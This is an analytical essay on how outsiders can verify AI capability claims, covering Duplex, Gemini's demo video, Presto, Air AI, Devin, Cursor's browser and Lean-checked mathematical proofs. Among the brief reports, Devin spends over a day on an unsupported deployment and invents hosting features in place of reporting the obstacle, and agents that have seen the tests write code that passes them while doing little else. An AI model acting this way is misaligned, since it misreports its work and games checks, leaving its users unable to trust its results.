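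Digital Trends, a technology news site, called the New York event "heavily controlled". Google chose the location and the task, and did not let reporters record the calls. The reporters could still choose what to say on the phone, and several tried to confuse Duplex. In the press reports that Gruber collected that month, Ron Amadeo of *Ars Technica* wrote that it worked flawlessly within the narrow limits of a restaurant booking. Lauren Goode of *Wired* confused it by asking about allergies and high chairs and offering 7:45 instead of 7:30. Another voice then took over and completed the reservation. Goode assumed that this was also software until a Google product manager told her it was a person.

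Goode's mistake suggests that nobody can confirm from the audio alone that a call was "fully automatic", since even a reporter trying to catch the system out could not hear when a person took over. The original, unedited file would not help without a record of who or what was speaking.

The trials showed that a working system existed, which some listeners in May had doubted, but not that it had worked equally well seven weeks earlier. The version reporters tried also opened each call by saying it was an automated service, a disclosure missing from the recordings played on stage. Google did not demonstrate haircut bookings in the trials. Scott Huffman, its vice-president of engineering for the Assistant, conceded that the May presentation "maybe made it look a little too polished".

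Google also told reporters that Duplex was completing four out of five reservations without an operator's help. By the end of the year it was available to some owners of Google's phones, and a reporter from VentureBeat filmed a call to a café in San Francisco. *Video Shows Google Duplex Making a Real Restaurant Reservation*, an article about that film, notes that Pichai had left it unclear whether the audience in May heard a typical call or one success among a hundred failures. A single filmed call could not show whether the May call was typical.

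The best later evidence comes from The New York Times' *Google's Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019). Google told the newspaper that a person placed about 25% of Duplex's calls and stepped in during about 15% of the rest. The software therefore handled about 64% of calls alone (0.75 × 0.85). The 80% figure that Google gave reporters in 2018 may have excluded calls that a person placed. If so, the fair comparison is with the 85% of software-placed calls in 2019 in which no person stepped in.

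The newspaper's own test found a higher share of human callers. Its reporters tried more than a dozen restaurants and secured four reservations, three of them through calls placed by people. One caller told a waiter that he wasn't a robot, and Google confirmed that he worked in a call centre. If people placed only 25% of calls, as Google said, they would place at least three out of four about 5% of the time. This is weak evidence against Google's figure, because two of the three calls went to the same restaurant. Google said it used a human caller there partly because it lacked signs that the restaurant accepted reservations.

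A human caller did not always mean that the software had failed, because Google also used people when it suspected that a user was a spammer. Calls without human help did not always end in a booking. The success rate of the system that made the calls in May 2018 remains unknown. The 2019 figures describe how Google ran the service a year later, but they do show that human help, which Pichai's presentation had not mentioned, was a normal part of the service.

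### The Gemini video and its hidden inputs

Critics of Duplex wondered what Google had cut from its recordings. "Hands-on with Gemini", the video that introduced Google's Gemini model in December 2023, raised a different problem because Google had added material to it. In the video, a person draws, gestures and moves objects on a table while talking to the model, and a voice responds almost at once. It recognises a duck from an unfinished sketch and follows a ball under moving cups. Google stated in a notice to viewers that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers.

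Google's staff had prompted Gemini with still images from the footage and typed questions, not with video or speech. Chen (2023) published many of the actual inputs in *How it's Made*, a post on Google's developer blog, and the technology news site TechCrunch compared them with the video.

| What the video shows | What Google's staff gave the model |
| --- | --- |
| A hand silently makes three gestures, and Gemini recognises rock, paper, scissors | Images of all three gestures together, with a typed question and the hint that it was a game |
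| A voice asks whether sketches of the Sun, Saturn and Earth are in the right order | A still image, with a typed instruction to consider the distance from the Sun and explain the reasoning |
| Gemini follows a ball under shuffled cups | Typed rules and two worked examples of a swap, followed by images of a new swap |

The extra help changed Gemini's answers. When Chen showed it only the closed fist, Gemini described a person knocking on a wooden door. Chen also said that Gemini sometimes lost track of the ball when someone swapped two empty cups.

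TechCrunch called the video fake. Robison (2023), in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*, quotes the Google vice-president's reply that it was "completely real", including all the prompts and responses. As far as anyone outside Google could tell, Hsiao was right about the responses, and TechCrunch accepted that Gemini had produced them. But a capability claim includes the conditions, and the video was a staged demonstration that misrepresented them. It appeared to show Gemini following live video and speech, when the model had answered typed questions about selected images.

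Oriol Vinyals, a research executive at Google DeepMind, instead defended the video as an illustration of what products built with Gemini "could look like", which he said Google had made to inspire developers. He also posted a version of the planets test in which Gemini answered without the hint about the Sun. That weakens one of TechCrunch's examples, although his prompt told Gemini that it was an expert on planets. TechCrunch also noticed that Chen's post did not explain the duck sequence and that Google had not said which version of Gemini appeared in the video.

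Outsiders could establish all this within about a day because Google had published the inputs. They would have learned much less from the video, which shows what a person did at a table and what a voice replied, but not what the model received.

The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for the US advertising industry, later opened an inquiry into whether the video accurately showed how Gemini responded to spoken and visual prompts, and how fast. BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video* (2024) reports that Google agreed to remove the video from search results and show it only beside the blog post that explains it. In return, the division closed the matter nine months after the video appeared, without examining the claims on their merits or ruling on whether Google had misled anyone.

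### What the SEC found at Presto

Self-regulators rely on companies to cooperate, but government agencies can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, so they can sometimes find out what no recording would reveal. Presto Automation, a Californian company, sold restaurants a voice system called Presto Voice that took orders at drive-through windows. In an order dated 14 January 2025, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto had misled investors about the system between November 2021 and May 2023.

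In five registration statements, Presto had claimed that the product eliminated human order taking. But the first version of its own technology, which it began to sell in September 2022, could not process an order without human workers. The software turned the customer's speech into text. Workers abroad, many of them in the Philippines and India, read the text and entered the order, and the software then read back a confirmation.

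A recording of such an order could have passed every test that people applied to Duplex, but it would still have misled listeners about what the software could do. The recording would have needed no editing, the customer would have had no warning, and the call would have been typical, because all orders worked this way.

Presto also published high rates of what it called "automated order completion" or "non-intervention", but it counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff.

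| Figure | What it measured |
| --- | --- |
| 95–99% | Orders completed without restaurant staff at the largest customer, which used another company's technology |
| 85% | Average share of orders completed without restaurant staff, for Presto's own technology |
| 100% | Orders that needed an off-site worker, in the first version of Presto's technology |
| About 70% | Orders that needed an off-site worker, in a newer version that Presto tried from June 2023 |

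Some executives knew the terms were misleading. In October 2022 one warned colleagues not to talk to customers about an "automation rate", because the term implied that nobody was supervising. In January 2023 another objected that Presto was telling investors about its accuracy "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". These messages are much stronger evidence than anything an outsider could have gathered at a drive-through. A financial analyst who covered Presto's shares did not know how much of the work people did until the company described it in a filing in November 2023.

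Presto began correcting its statements in October 2023, after it learned of the SEC's investigation. Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus?* then compared the new figure of 70% with a claim from that August that Presto Voice took more than 95% of orders "without any human intervention". The investigation therefore brought out the main facts more than a year before the SEC published its order.

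No court tested the SEC's findings in the order. Presto settled without admitting or denying them, and they do not bind anyone else. The SEC did not have to prove that Presto intended to deceive, because negligence is enough under the main provision it applied. Presto had received about $49.8 million from share sales connected with its stock-market listing in September 2022, and raised another $9.5 million in May 2023. The SEC ordered it to commit no further violations and imposed no fine after considering its poor finances.

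### The duty to have evidence first

Before September 2022, every unit of Presto Voice in commercial use ran on technology from a supplier, Hi Auto. Presto claimed that these units eliminated human order taking too. The SEC objected that Presto had no "adequate basis" for the claim, since it did not know in detail what Hi Auto's technology could do or how much human help it needed. The SEC did not say that the claim was false, and its objection applies well beyond Presto.

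US advertising law has a general rule of this kind. Under a long-standing policy of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, advertisers must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. The amount of evidence required depends on the claim, and an advertiser who says that tests prove something must already have those tests. An advertiser who lacked good evidence at the time cannot defend the claim by showing that it turned out to be true or by running tests later.

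This rule is particularly useful when a system can no longer be run, because the evidence must predate the advertisement and an agency can still ask for it. Suppose Larkfield advertises Ledger as able to do a small firm's bookkeeping, then retires it a year later. The FTC could still ask what tests Larkfield had on the day of the announcement. The film of a single tax return would be weak evidence that Ledger could do a firm's bookkeeping.

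Air AI, an Arizona company, sold business coaching, software and licences to resell its "conversational AI", a voice agent sometimes called Odin. It advertised the agent as a replacement for human sales and customer service staff. In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025), filed on 25 August, the FTC alleged that the company and its owners had taken roughly $19 million from customers through deceptive marketing since February 2023. Packages of coaching and software cost $15,000 to $30,000, and licences cost up to $100,000. The FTC also alleged that the software was "glitchy" and did not perform as advertised, and that one promised analytics tool never appeared.

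These are allegations, and even the FTC's accounts of them differ. The complaint puts customers' losses at as much as $100,000 each, while the FTC's press release about it gives the figure as $250,000. Much of the case also concerns promised earnings and refunds that customers did not receive. The $19 million therefore doesn't measure how badly Odin worked, since a company can make false promises about earnings while selling a voice agent that works well.

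In March 2026 the FTC announced a settlement that would ban Air AI and its operators from selling business opportunities and from making claims about earnings without adequate evidence. The proposed order includes a judgment of $18 million, but the FTC agreed to suspend all but $50,000 of it because the defendants could not pay. Such an order has legal force only after a judge approves and signs it, and in May the FTC's website still listed the case as pending.

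A settlement also limits what outsiders learn about the technology. A trial could have made public any tests Air AI had run on Odin and let the company challenge the FTC's account of how the software performed. Without a trial, the most detailed official description of Odin is still the complaint, which the FTC wrote to win a case.

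## Published code and screen recordings: demonstrations of coding agents

A demonstration of a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and corrects software, is often easier to check than one of a voice agent. A screen recording shows file names, commands, error messages and clock times, some of which outsiders can compare with public records, while a recorded phone call contains little they can compare with anything else. If the developer also publishes the code that the system wrote, outsiders can run it even if they never had access to the system.

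### What Cognition claimed for Devin

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced Devin as "the first AI software engineer". Devin had a command line, a code editor and a web browser, and only selected users could try it. In the launch statement, quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Is the "AI developer" a threat to jobs*, Cognition said Devin had achieved the best score yet on a benchmark called SWE-bench, passed engineering interviews at "leading AI companies" and completed real jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work.

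The claim about the interviews is the hardest of these to check. The statement names no companies, and Cognition's chief executive does not mention the interviews in the launch post (Wu, 2024, *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*). Outsiders could not check the claim because they had no questions or answers to examine and no company to ask.

The SWE-bench score came with much more evidence. The benchmark consists of 2,294 real problems from popular open-source Python projects. Each problem pairs an issue, such as a bug report, with the change the project's programmers made to resolve it. The system receives the issue and the code from before that change, and has to write its own change. The benchmark then runs a set of tests, at least one of which failed before the programmers' change and passed after it. The system gets credit only if every test passes.

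Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) appeared three days after the launch. The company ran Devin on a random quarter of the problems, 570 in all, with a standard prompt, no further human input and a limit of 45 minutes each. Devin solved 79 of them, or 13.86%. The best earlier score was 1.96%, or 4.80% for a model that was told which files to edit. A different random sample could have moved Devin's score by two or three percentage points, far too little to close the gap. Cognition acknowledged that the comparison was not strictly like for like, since Devin could move around the whole project and the earlier models could not.

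The company also published Devin's edits and the program that scored them. Anyone can apply the edits to the old code, run the tests and count the successes. The edits don't show how Devin produced them. Correct solutions to all these problems were already on the internet, and Cognition said that Devin's underlying models were trained on data that included the projects. To stop Devin from looking up answers, the company removed later versions of the code from Devin's workspace, then inspected the successful runs by hand. Outsiders with only the edits have to rely on Cognition's account of that inspection, the time limit and the absence of human help.

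Some readers wrongly applied Devin's SWE-bench score to freelance work. In *Introducing Devin*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, the author wondered whether Devin could do real Upwork jobs "13.8% of the time". SWE-bench measures repairs to existing Python projects that have tests. A freelancer also has to find out what the client wants, and the evidence that Devin could do this was a video.

### The Upwork video

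The video's caption invited people to watch Devin "make money taking on messy Upwork tasks". In April, Carl Brown, a software engineer with 35 years' experience, went through it frame by frame on his YouTube channel, Internet of Bugs (2024). He compared what was on the screen with the client's advertisement and the public code repository the client wanted to use.

80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* reproduces the advertisement. The client wanted to run the repository's models, which detect road damage in images. He asked for an estimate and for detailed instructions for doing this on EC2, Amazon's computer rental service. Cognition gave Devin only the advertisement's first sentence, which mentions running the models, and told it to "figure it out". Devin wrote and debugged code, ran a model and compiled a report on the output, but did not produce the instructions.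 The client later posted his own video, titled "Devin didn't solve my computer vision project".

Brown also listed what the instructions should have contained. *Can Devin ai actually replace web developers?* (2024) summarises his list as the type of computer to rent, the operating system, how to make four-year-old software work, and how to move data on and off the machine. A freelancer would have had to discuss some of this with the client, and Devin asked about none of it. But 80 Level points out that Devin could hardly deliver something Cognition had left out of its prompt. The video doesn't show Devin attempting the real job, so it is no evidence that Devin would have failed it.

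Part of the video seemed to show Devin finding and fixing errors in the client's repository. Brown found that one of the files wasn't in the repository. Devin had created it, so it was correcting its own mistakes. The repository already contained instructions for running the models, and Brown got the same result by setting up a suitable rented computer and running two commands. This took him about 36 minutes, and he posted an uncut recording. He worked out from the times visible on Devin's screen that Devin had taken at least six hours and perhaps more than a day.

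The missing file is the strongest of these findings, because anyone can look through the repository and confirm it. The comparison of times is less informative, because Devin's elapsed time may include hours spent waiting for a person, and Brown had presumably studied the video before he started his own attempt. A slow agent can also be worth using if it is cheap enough. Critics also noticed that someone had typed "road damage" into Upwork's search box, which means Cognition did not pick the job at random. That is normal for a promotional video, but it is unclear how many other jobs Devin had tried.

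The caption on Cognition's video was misleading because it described a different task from the one in the recording. Brown did not accuse Cognition of faking the footage, and everything he objected to was visible to anyone who paused the video and knew where to look. Tangermann's *The "First AI Software Engineer" Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks* quotes him as calling Devin's work "kind of impressive" but the promise that viewers would see it get paid "just a lie".

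Turing Post's profile of Cognition reports that the company's team "jumped in to clarify" after the criticism spread. Gergely Orosz's 18 April newsletter was headlined "Devin reversing ambitious claims" (Orosz, *The Pulse #90*), which suggests that the clarification was at least partly a retreat.

Some people who had used Devin defended it. Three days before Brown's video, the developer Shawn Wang told people to ignore anyone who hadn't used it. According to Turing Post, he had tried Devin on several projects and found it slow, expensive and clumsy with version control, but still the best coding agent he had seen. Wang later joined Cognition. His experience was better evidence of Devin's general ability than anything Brown could get from a recording, but it had no bearing on whether the recording showed a completed Upwork job.

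### Twenty tasks for the released product

Cognition opened Devin to customers in December 2024, starting at $500 a month. Three members of Answer.AI, a research laboratory, ran the most detailed early trial (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025, *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*). They gave Devin 20 tasks over a month and published a description of each. Devin succeeded at three, failed at 14, and had inconclusive results on the other three.

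| Kind of task | Successes | Failures | Inconclusive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Creating a new project | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Research | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analysing existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Modifying existing code | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The tasks came from the team's own work and interests. Devin first copied data from a Notion database into Google Sheets, which took about an hour and a few minutes of human attention. It then successfully wrote a program that tracked the historical positions of Jupiter and Saturn. Encouraged, the team tried a wider range of tasks, and most went badly. One member spent several hours on a feature with Devin, gave up, and wrote it alone in about 90 minutes.

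The people who set the tasks also graded them, and some grades could have been different. They counted research on a Discord bot as a success although the code was not entirely correct, because they mainly wanted the general idea. They also asked Devin to deploy several applications in a way that the hosting service Railway does not support. Devin spent more than a day on it and invented features that Railway doesn't have, and they recorded the result as inconclusive. A stricter grader might have called this a failure, since a competent engineer would have reported the problem.

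Three of the 14 failures involved nbdev, a tool for developing software in notebooks that Answer.AI relies on but many programmers never use. Even if the tasks were a random sample of the team's work, there were only 20 of them, so the true success rate could have been anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

A developer at the AI company Liquid AI had reached a similar result a few weeks earlier. *Testing Devin* (2024) describes ten tasks on the company's chat application, which cost $212 in total. Devin fully completed only the simplest task and partly completed one other.

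Answer.AI's 15% is close to Cognition's 13.86% on SWE-bench by coincidence, so the trial didn't confirm Cognition's score. The trial used different tasks, people helped Devin with some of them, and the product had been in development for another nine months. Scores on this kind of benchmark had also risen sharply in the meantime. *Hands-on Experience with Devin*, an article on Stanford's computer science site, puts the best result on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version, at 0.33% in October 2023 and 55% at the start of 2025.

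The trial tested a later version of Devin on different tasks, so it is only indirect evidence about the 2024 video. It is more relevant to the broad claim that Devin was a software engineer. Products usually improve over nine months, so frequent failures on ordinary work in January 2025 make it unlikely that the March 2024 version could do such work reliably. This inference assumes that Cognition was not selling a weaker system than the one it had filmed.

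Turing Post describes the January 2025 trial as a test of a much earlier product. It reports that development teams now get the clearest value from Devin on well-defined work such as software upgrades, migrations and finding unreliable tests. Agents plan the work, make the changes, test them and submit the result for a person to review. Open-ended product work still needs careful instructions.

Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* reports that Mercedes-Benz cut the time needed to modernise an old system from eight months to eight days, and that the Brazilian bank Itaú fixes 70% of its security vulnerabilities automatically with Devin. These figures come from Cognition, which sells Devin. In September 2026 the Cognition engineer Eric Lu announced the factors of RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number, which he found with software he had developed and operated with Devin. Anyone can check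 the factors by multiplying them, but this does not show how much of the work Lu did himself.

### Cursor's browser

In another launch demonstration, Devin added a feature to an open-source program called mprocs. Its proposed change is public on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A programmer could judge the change line by line, and one forum commenter found it far more interesting than the video.

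Cursor, which makes programming tools, published a much larger project in January 2026. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how the company set hundreds of agents to build a web browser "from scratch". Some planned the work, others wrote the code, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. The agents ran for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code in about 1,000 files. Lin linked to the code, which Cursor had put on GitHub as FastRender.

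Programmers soon found that the repository had no instructions for building the browser and that its automatic checks were failing. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, tried building the browser on 19 January, a couple of days after the announcement. He noted that Cursor seemed to have fixed both problems within the previous 24 hours, and he followed the new instructions on a Mac and got a working browser window.

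Willison opened Google's home page and his own website. Both were legible and looked mostly correct, but Google's buttons had the wrong style, a huge plus sign floated near one of them, and his site repeatedly showed the wrong form of a closing quotation mark. He called the results "very impressive". Earlier that month he had predicted that someone would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029, and this was roughly the quality he had in mind. Lin then discussed the project with him in a 47-minute recorded interview.

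Within a few days, outsiders had therefore established that the browser existed, worked on at least two real pages, and was well short of a finished product. Lin's post had not made this clear. The number of lines measures how much the agents wrote, and a badly written program can be longer than a good one. Answer.AI had made this complaint about Devin, whose code was often much more complicated than the task required.

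The same post contains two claims that are harder to check. The first is that agents spent over three weeks converting Cursor's own product from one web framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The second is that an agent made video rendering in an upcoming product 25 times faster. Lin says the conversion passed early checks but still needed careful review. For these claims, the post provides a description and an image of the proposed change, but no program that readers can build.

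### How to examine the code

The first step is to build the program on a computer other than the developer's, which catches missing files and undocumented steps. Willison built a repaired version, so his build doesn't show whether the browser worked when Cursor announced it. Checking that would require building the last version from before the announcement. That version is still available because Git, the system most programmers use to track changes, keeps every earlier version the developer has published.

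The next step is to run tests that the agent did not see. An agent that has seen the tests can write code that passes them and does little else. Cognition reported that Devin's success rate rose from 13.86% to 23% on a sample of 100 when it was given the final tests along with the problem. Some of that gain was legitimate, because tests also show what the programmers want. For example, one problem required an error message whose exact wording nobody could have guessed from the issue.

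Any ordinary website can serve as an unseen test of a browser, as Willison's did. A compiler, which translates a program into instructions that a computer can run, suits this kind of check even better. In February 2026, Anthropic published a C compiler that was also written by agents. An outsider can compile any C program with both this compiler and an established one, then compare what the two versions do. So many C programs exist that no developer could have prepared for all of them.

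Making small changes to the program is also useful. Answer.AI asked Devin for a minimal example of a colour theme for a web page, and Devin returned a page that looked right. The team discovered that the theme did nothing, and that the colours came from the default settings, only when a member tried to modify it. An authentic screenshot or video of the page would not have revealed the problem.

A program's change history can show whether it grew step by step or was added in a few large pieces, and whether somebody made urgent repairs just before a demonstration. It is weaker evidence about who did the work. Git records a name and date with each change, but it takes both from the computer where the change is made, and a developer can rewrite the history before publishing it, so an employee's correction can appear under an agent's name.

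Checking for copied code matters most when a company says its agents started from nothing. Willison argued that the browser's obvious display errors showed Cursor had not simply wrapped an existing rendering engine, the part that turns a web page's code into an image. The errors are good evidence against a complete borrowed engine, but they don't rule out smaller borrowed parts. A browser could use somebody else's code to read a page and still draw the buttons wrongly. The instructions Willison followed also download a separate component called ecma-rs. Establishing what "from scratch" covers requires finding out who wrote such components, and when. Code that a model reproduces from its training data is harder to detect, because the model may change the names and layout.

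Finally, someone has to compare the result with the original request. Devin's code for the Upwork job could have passed every technical check and still not been what the client asked for. Brown could show the mismatch only because the advertisement was public. When a company writes its own task, outsiders often see only its later summary, which may present whatever the agent produced as the original task.

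### What the code does not record

A repository contains the attempt that the company chose to publish. Lin is fairly open about designs that failed. In one early version, agents claimed tasks through a shared file, and twenty of them worked only as fast as two or three. But Lin's post omits how many browsers Cursor's agents started and abandoned, so a reader can't tell whether another week-long run would produce one that works. Cognition likewise referred to Upwork "jobs", but its launch post showed only one.

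Human steering is just as hard to see. Lin writes that getting the agents to cooperate and stay focused took extensive experimentation with prompts. A person who rewrites the prompts after a run goes wrong is helping the system, even without editing any code. Readers also have to rely on the company's account for the number of agents. Lin's post refers to hundreds working at once, while the title of Willison's interview, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, describes a browser built by "thousands of parallel agents". Both figures may be right for different periods or ways of counting, but nobody can check this by reading the browser's code.

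Lin reports that the agents used "trillions of tokens", the fragments of text that language models read and write, but gives no price. At, say, one dollar per million tokens, each trillion would cost a million dollars. Prices differ greatly between models and between new and repeated text, so the actual cost could have been several times higher or lower. Liquid AI's developer could report the cost of ten tasks to the dollar because the company had paid for them.

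## Results that can be checked without the system: mathematical proofs by unreleased models

Anyone can check the factors of RSA-260 by multiplying them, whether they came from Devin, an engineer or a guess. Such an output is a self-checking result, meaning that people can establish that it is correct without the system that produced it. Mathematical proofs work in a similar way. A proof can take decades to find, but a reader can check that each step follows from the earlier ones without knowing where the proof came from. This has let developers support strong claims about models that outsiders have never been able to use.

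### The 2025 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had solved five of that year's six problems. Both models scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, so people had to grade them.

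| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graders | Three former Olympiad medallists, who had to agree on every score | The Olympiad's own coordinators, using the criteria for students |
| Conditions, according to the company | Two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet | The same time limit, with general hints about Olympiad problems in the instructions |
| Outside observer of the run | None | None |
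| Published | The proofs | The proofs |

Google DeepMind's graders were more independent than OpenAI's, but this matters less because any mathematician can download OpenAI's proofs and grade them again. Regrading can't check the conditions under which the models produced the proofs. The Olympiad's organisers said at the time that a correct proof is valid whoever or whatever wrote it, but that they could not validate the companies' methods, including the computing power and any human involvement, or say whether anyone could reproduce the results.

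### How Lean checks a proof

Human graders can manage ten short proofs, but in October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers at once. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

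A complete Lean proof can fit on one line. The pseudonymous author Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, uses the sum 2 + 2 = 4, which looks like this:

```
theorem small_sum : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The statement is between the colon and `:=`, and the proof comes after `:=`. Here the proof is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, computes both sides from the definition of addition and gets the same number. If the statement were 2 + 2 = 5, the kernel would reject the proof. Longer proofs cite theorems that Lean has already accepted, and the kernel checks that each one has exactly the form the next step needs.

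An author can get a false statement through by assuming it:

```
axiom shortcut : 2 + 2 = 5
theorem wrong_sum : 2 + 2 = 5 := shortcut
#print axioms wrong_sum
```

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so the second line passes. The third line makes Lean list every axiom the theorem depends on, and the list contains `shortcut`. Most mathematics in Lean needs at most three standard axioms, so any other axiom on the list needs an explanation.

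The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. The disproof passed Lean's kernel only because of a missing check, as Lean's creator explains (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). It also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written kernel, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix for their kernel an hour after receiving the bug report.

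Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and a single command rechecks a proof with all of them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of these, con-leche, as the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proven consistent. Claude wrote the kernel and its consistency proof under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner. Mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November. Breitner says he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*).

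### What people still have to read

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* lists the four questions that Xena's post recommends asking about any Lean proof: whether the formal statement matches the announced one, whether the code compiles, whether it uses only the stated axioms, and whether a second kernel also accepts the proof. A computer can answer all of these except the first, which a person has to answer.

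Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. Suppose someone writes in Lean that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. The statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but it looks right and Lean accepts it as well-formed. The mistake would show up as soon as someone tried to prove it.

A more common mistake is to prove a true statement that is weaker than the one announced. Artificial Wasteland, a personal website, applied the four questions to its own 26 Lean files. All six kernels used accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site went beyond what the files proved. Among 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 (13%) where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since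 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not said that the code covered the main results, though a reader could assume so from the words "with Lean code".

Reading the statement can take a lot of work. In October the company Axiom published a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. The author argues that the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable, because an error in the list of groups would probably make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. But a proof doesn't rule out a statement that is too weak, since weakening a true statement makes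 it easier to prove.

Running the check can also require a more powerful machine than an ordinary computer. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile it, and succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Even when the formal statement is right, the Lean proof may differ from the argument in the accompanying paper. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down. It reports that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Readers can rely on the theorem that Lean checked, but have to judge the written argument separately. The paper also shows that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical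 prose, though a mathematician can still compare a particular theorem with its Lean version.

### The Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI's Yang–Mills result shows how much work such a comparison can take. Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists use it constantly, but nobody had proved that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Proving this is half of a problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had proved it, but it showed the proof only to five physicists (Lausson, 2026, *OpenAI affirme avoir résolu l'une des plus grandes énigmes de la physique*). They included David Gross, a Nobel laureate, and Arthur Jaffe, who co-wrote the official statement of the problem.

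For the next two weeks, other mathematicians could not check the result. The committee began to release the proof on 10 November, but part of it was still missing (Lausson, 2026, *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*). By 12 November, the committee had affirmed the Lean version, but the 1,147-page written proof was still unavailable (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*).

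In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), the committee members, Douglas, Gross and colleagues, describe how they checked the result. A computer had already confirmed that the formal proof was valid. The hard question was whether the theorem it proved was the one OpenAI had announced. At first, the formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory OpenAI's models had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, much as proving that there is an odd number above a million does not prove that there is a prime one. The committee then wrote stronger tests of its own, and the construction passed them.

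Douglas and colleagues also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work its construction relies on. The missing credits do not affect whether the theorem is true, but they matter to the capability claim. Readers need them to tell how much of the construction the models invented and how much came from earlier researchers. Checking the proof in Lean does not show this, because Lean only verifies that each step follows.

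OpenAI had approached the physicists, and some press reports said that OpenAI had chosen them. This doesn't affect the proof's validity, since anyone can now run the code. It could have affected their judgements about the formal theorem and about credit, although both went against OpenAI. The committee defended a short delay before publication but decided that it should not set such a policy itself. On 25 November it released everything it still held, marked as unassessed.

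### Two proofs that VP ≠ VNP

Two days earlier, first Anthropic and then OpenAI had published proofs of a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers, a matrix, into a single number. For both, you choose one entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiply the chosen entries, and add up the products for every possible choice. The permanent is this plain sum:

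perm(*A*) = Σ_σ *a*₁,σ(1) × *a*₂,σ(2) × … × *a*ₙ,σ(n),

where σ runs over all the possible choices. The determinant is the same sum, except that half of the products have a minus sign. The matrix with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9 has determinant 0 and permanent 450, as Gil (2026) works out in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*.

The determinant and the permanent of a 20 × 20 matrix each combine about 2.4 billion billion products. The determinant's minus signs make a shortcut possible, so a computer can calculate the determinant in a few thousand operations. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only addition and multiplication. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on Computational Complexity, explains how this became a question about two classes of polynomials. VP contains those that can be computed with a reasonably small number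 of additions and multiplications. VNP contains certain very long sums of such polynomials, including the permanent. If the permanent is outside VP, the two classes differ.

Anthropic's theorem states that computing the permanent of an *n* × *n* matrix takes at least 2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) operations, for some constant *c*. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 instead of 4/3, as Aaronson (2026) notes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. If *c* is 1 and logarithms are base 2, Anthropic's bound equals *n*^((log *n*)^(1/3)).

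| *n* | Anthropic's bound | OpenAI's bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | *n*^2.2 | *n*^1.8 |
| 1,000,000 | *n*^2.7 | *n*^2.1 |
| 10^300 | *n*^10 | *n*^5.6 |

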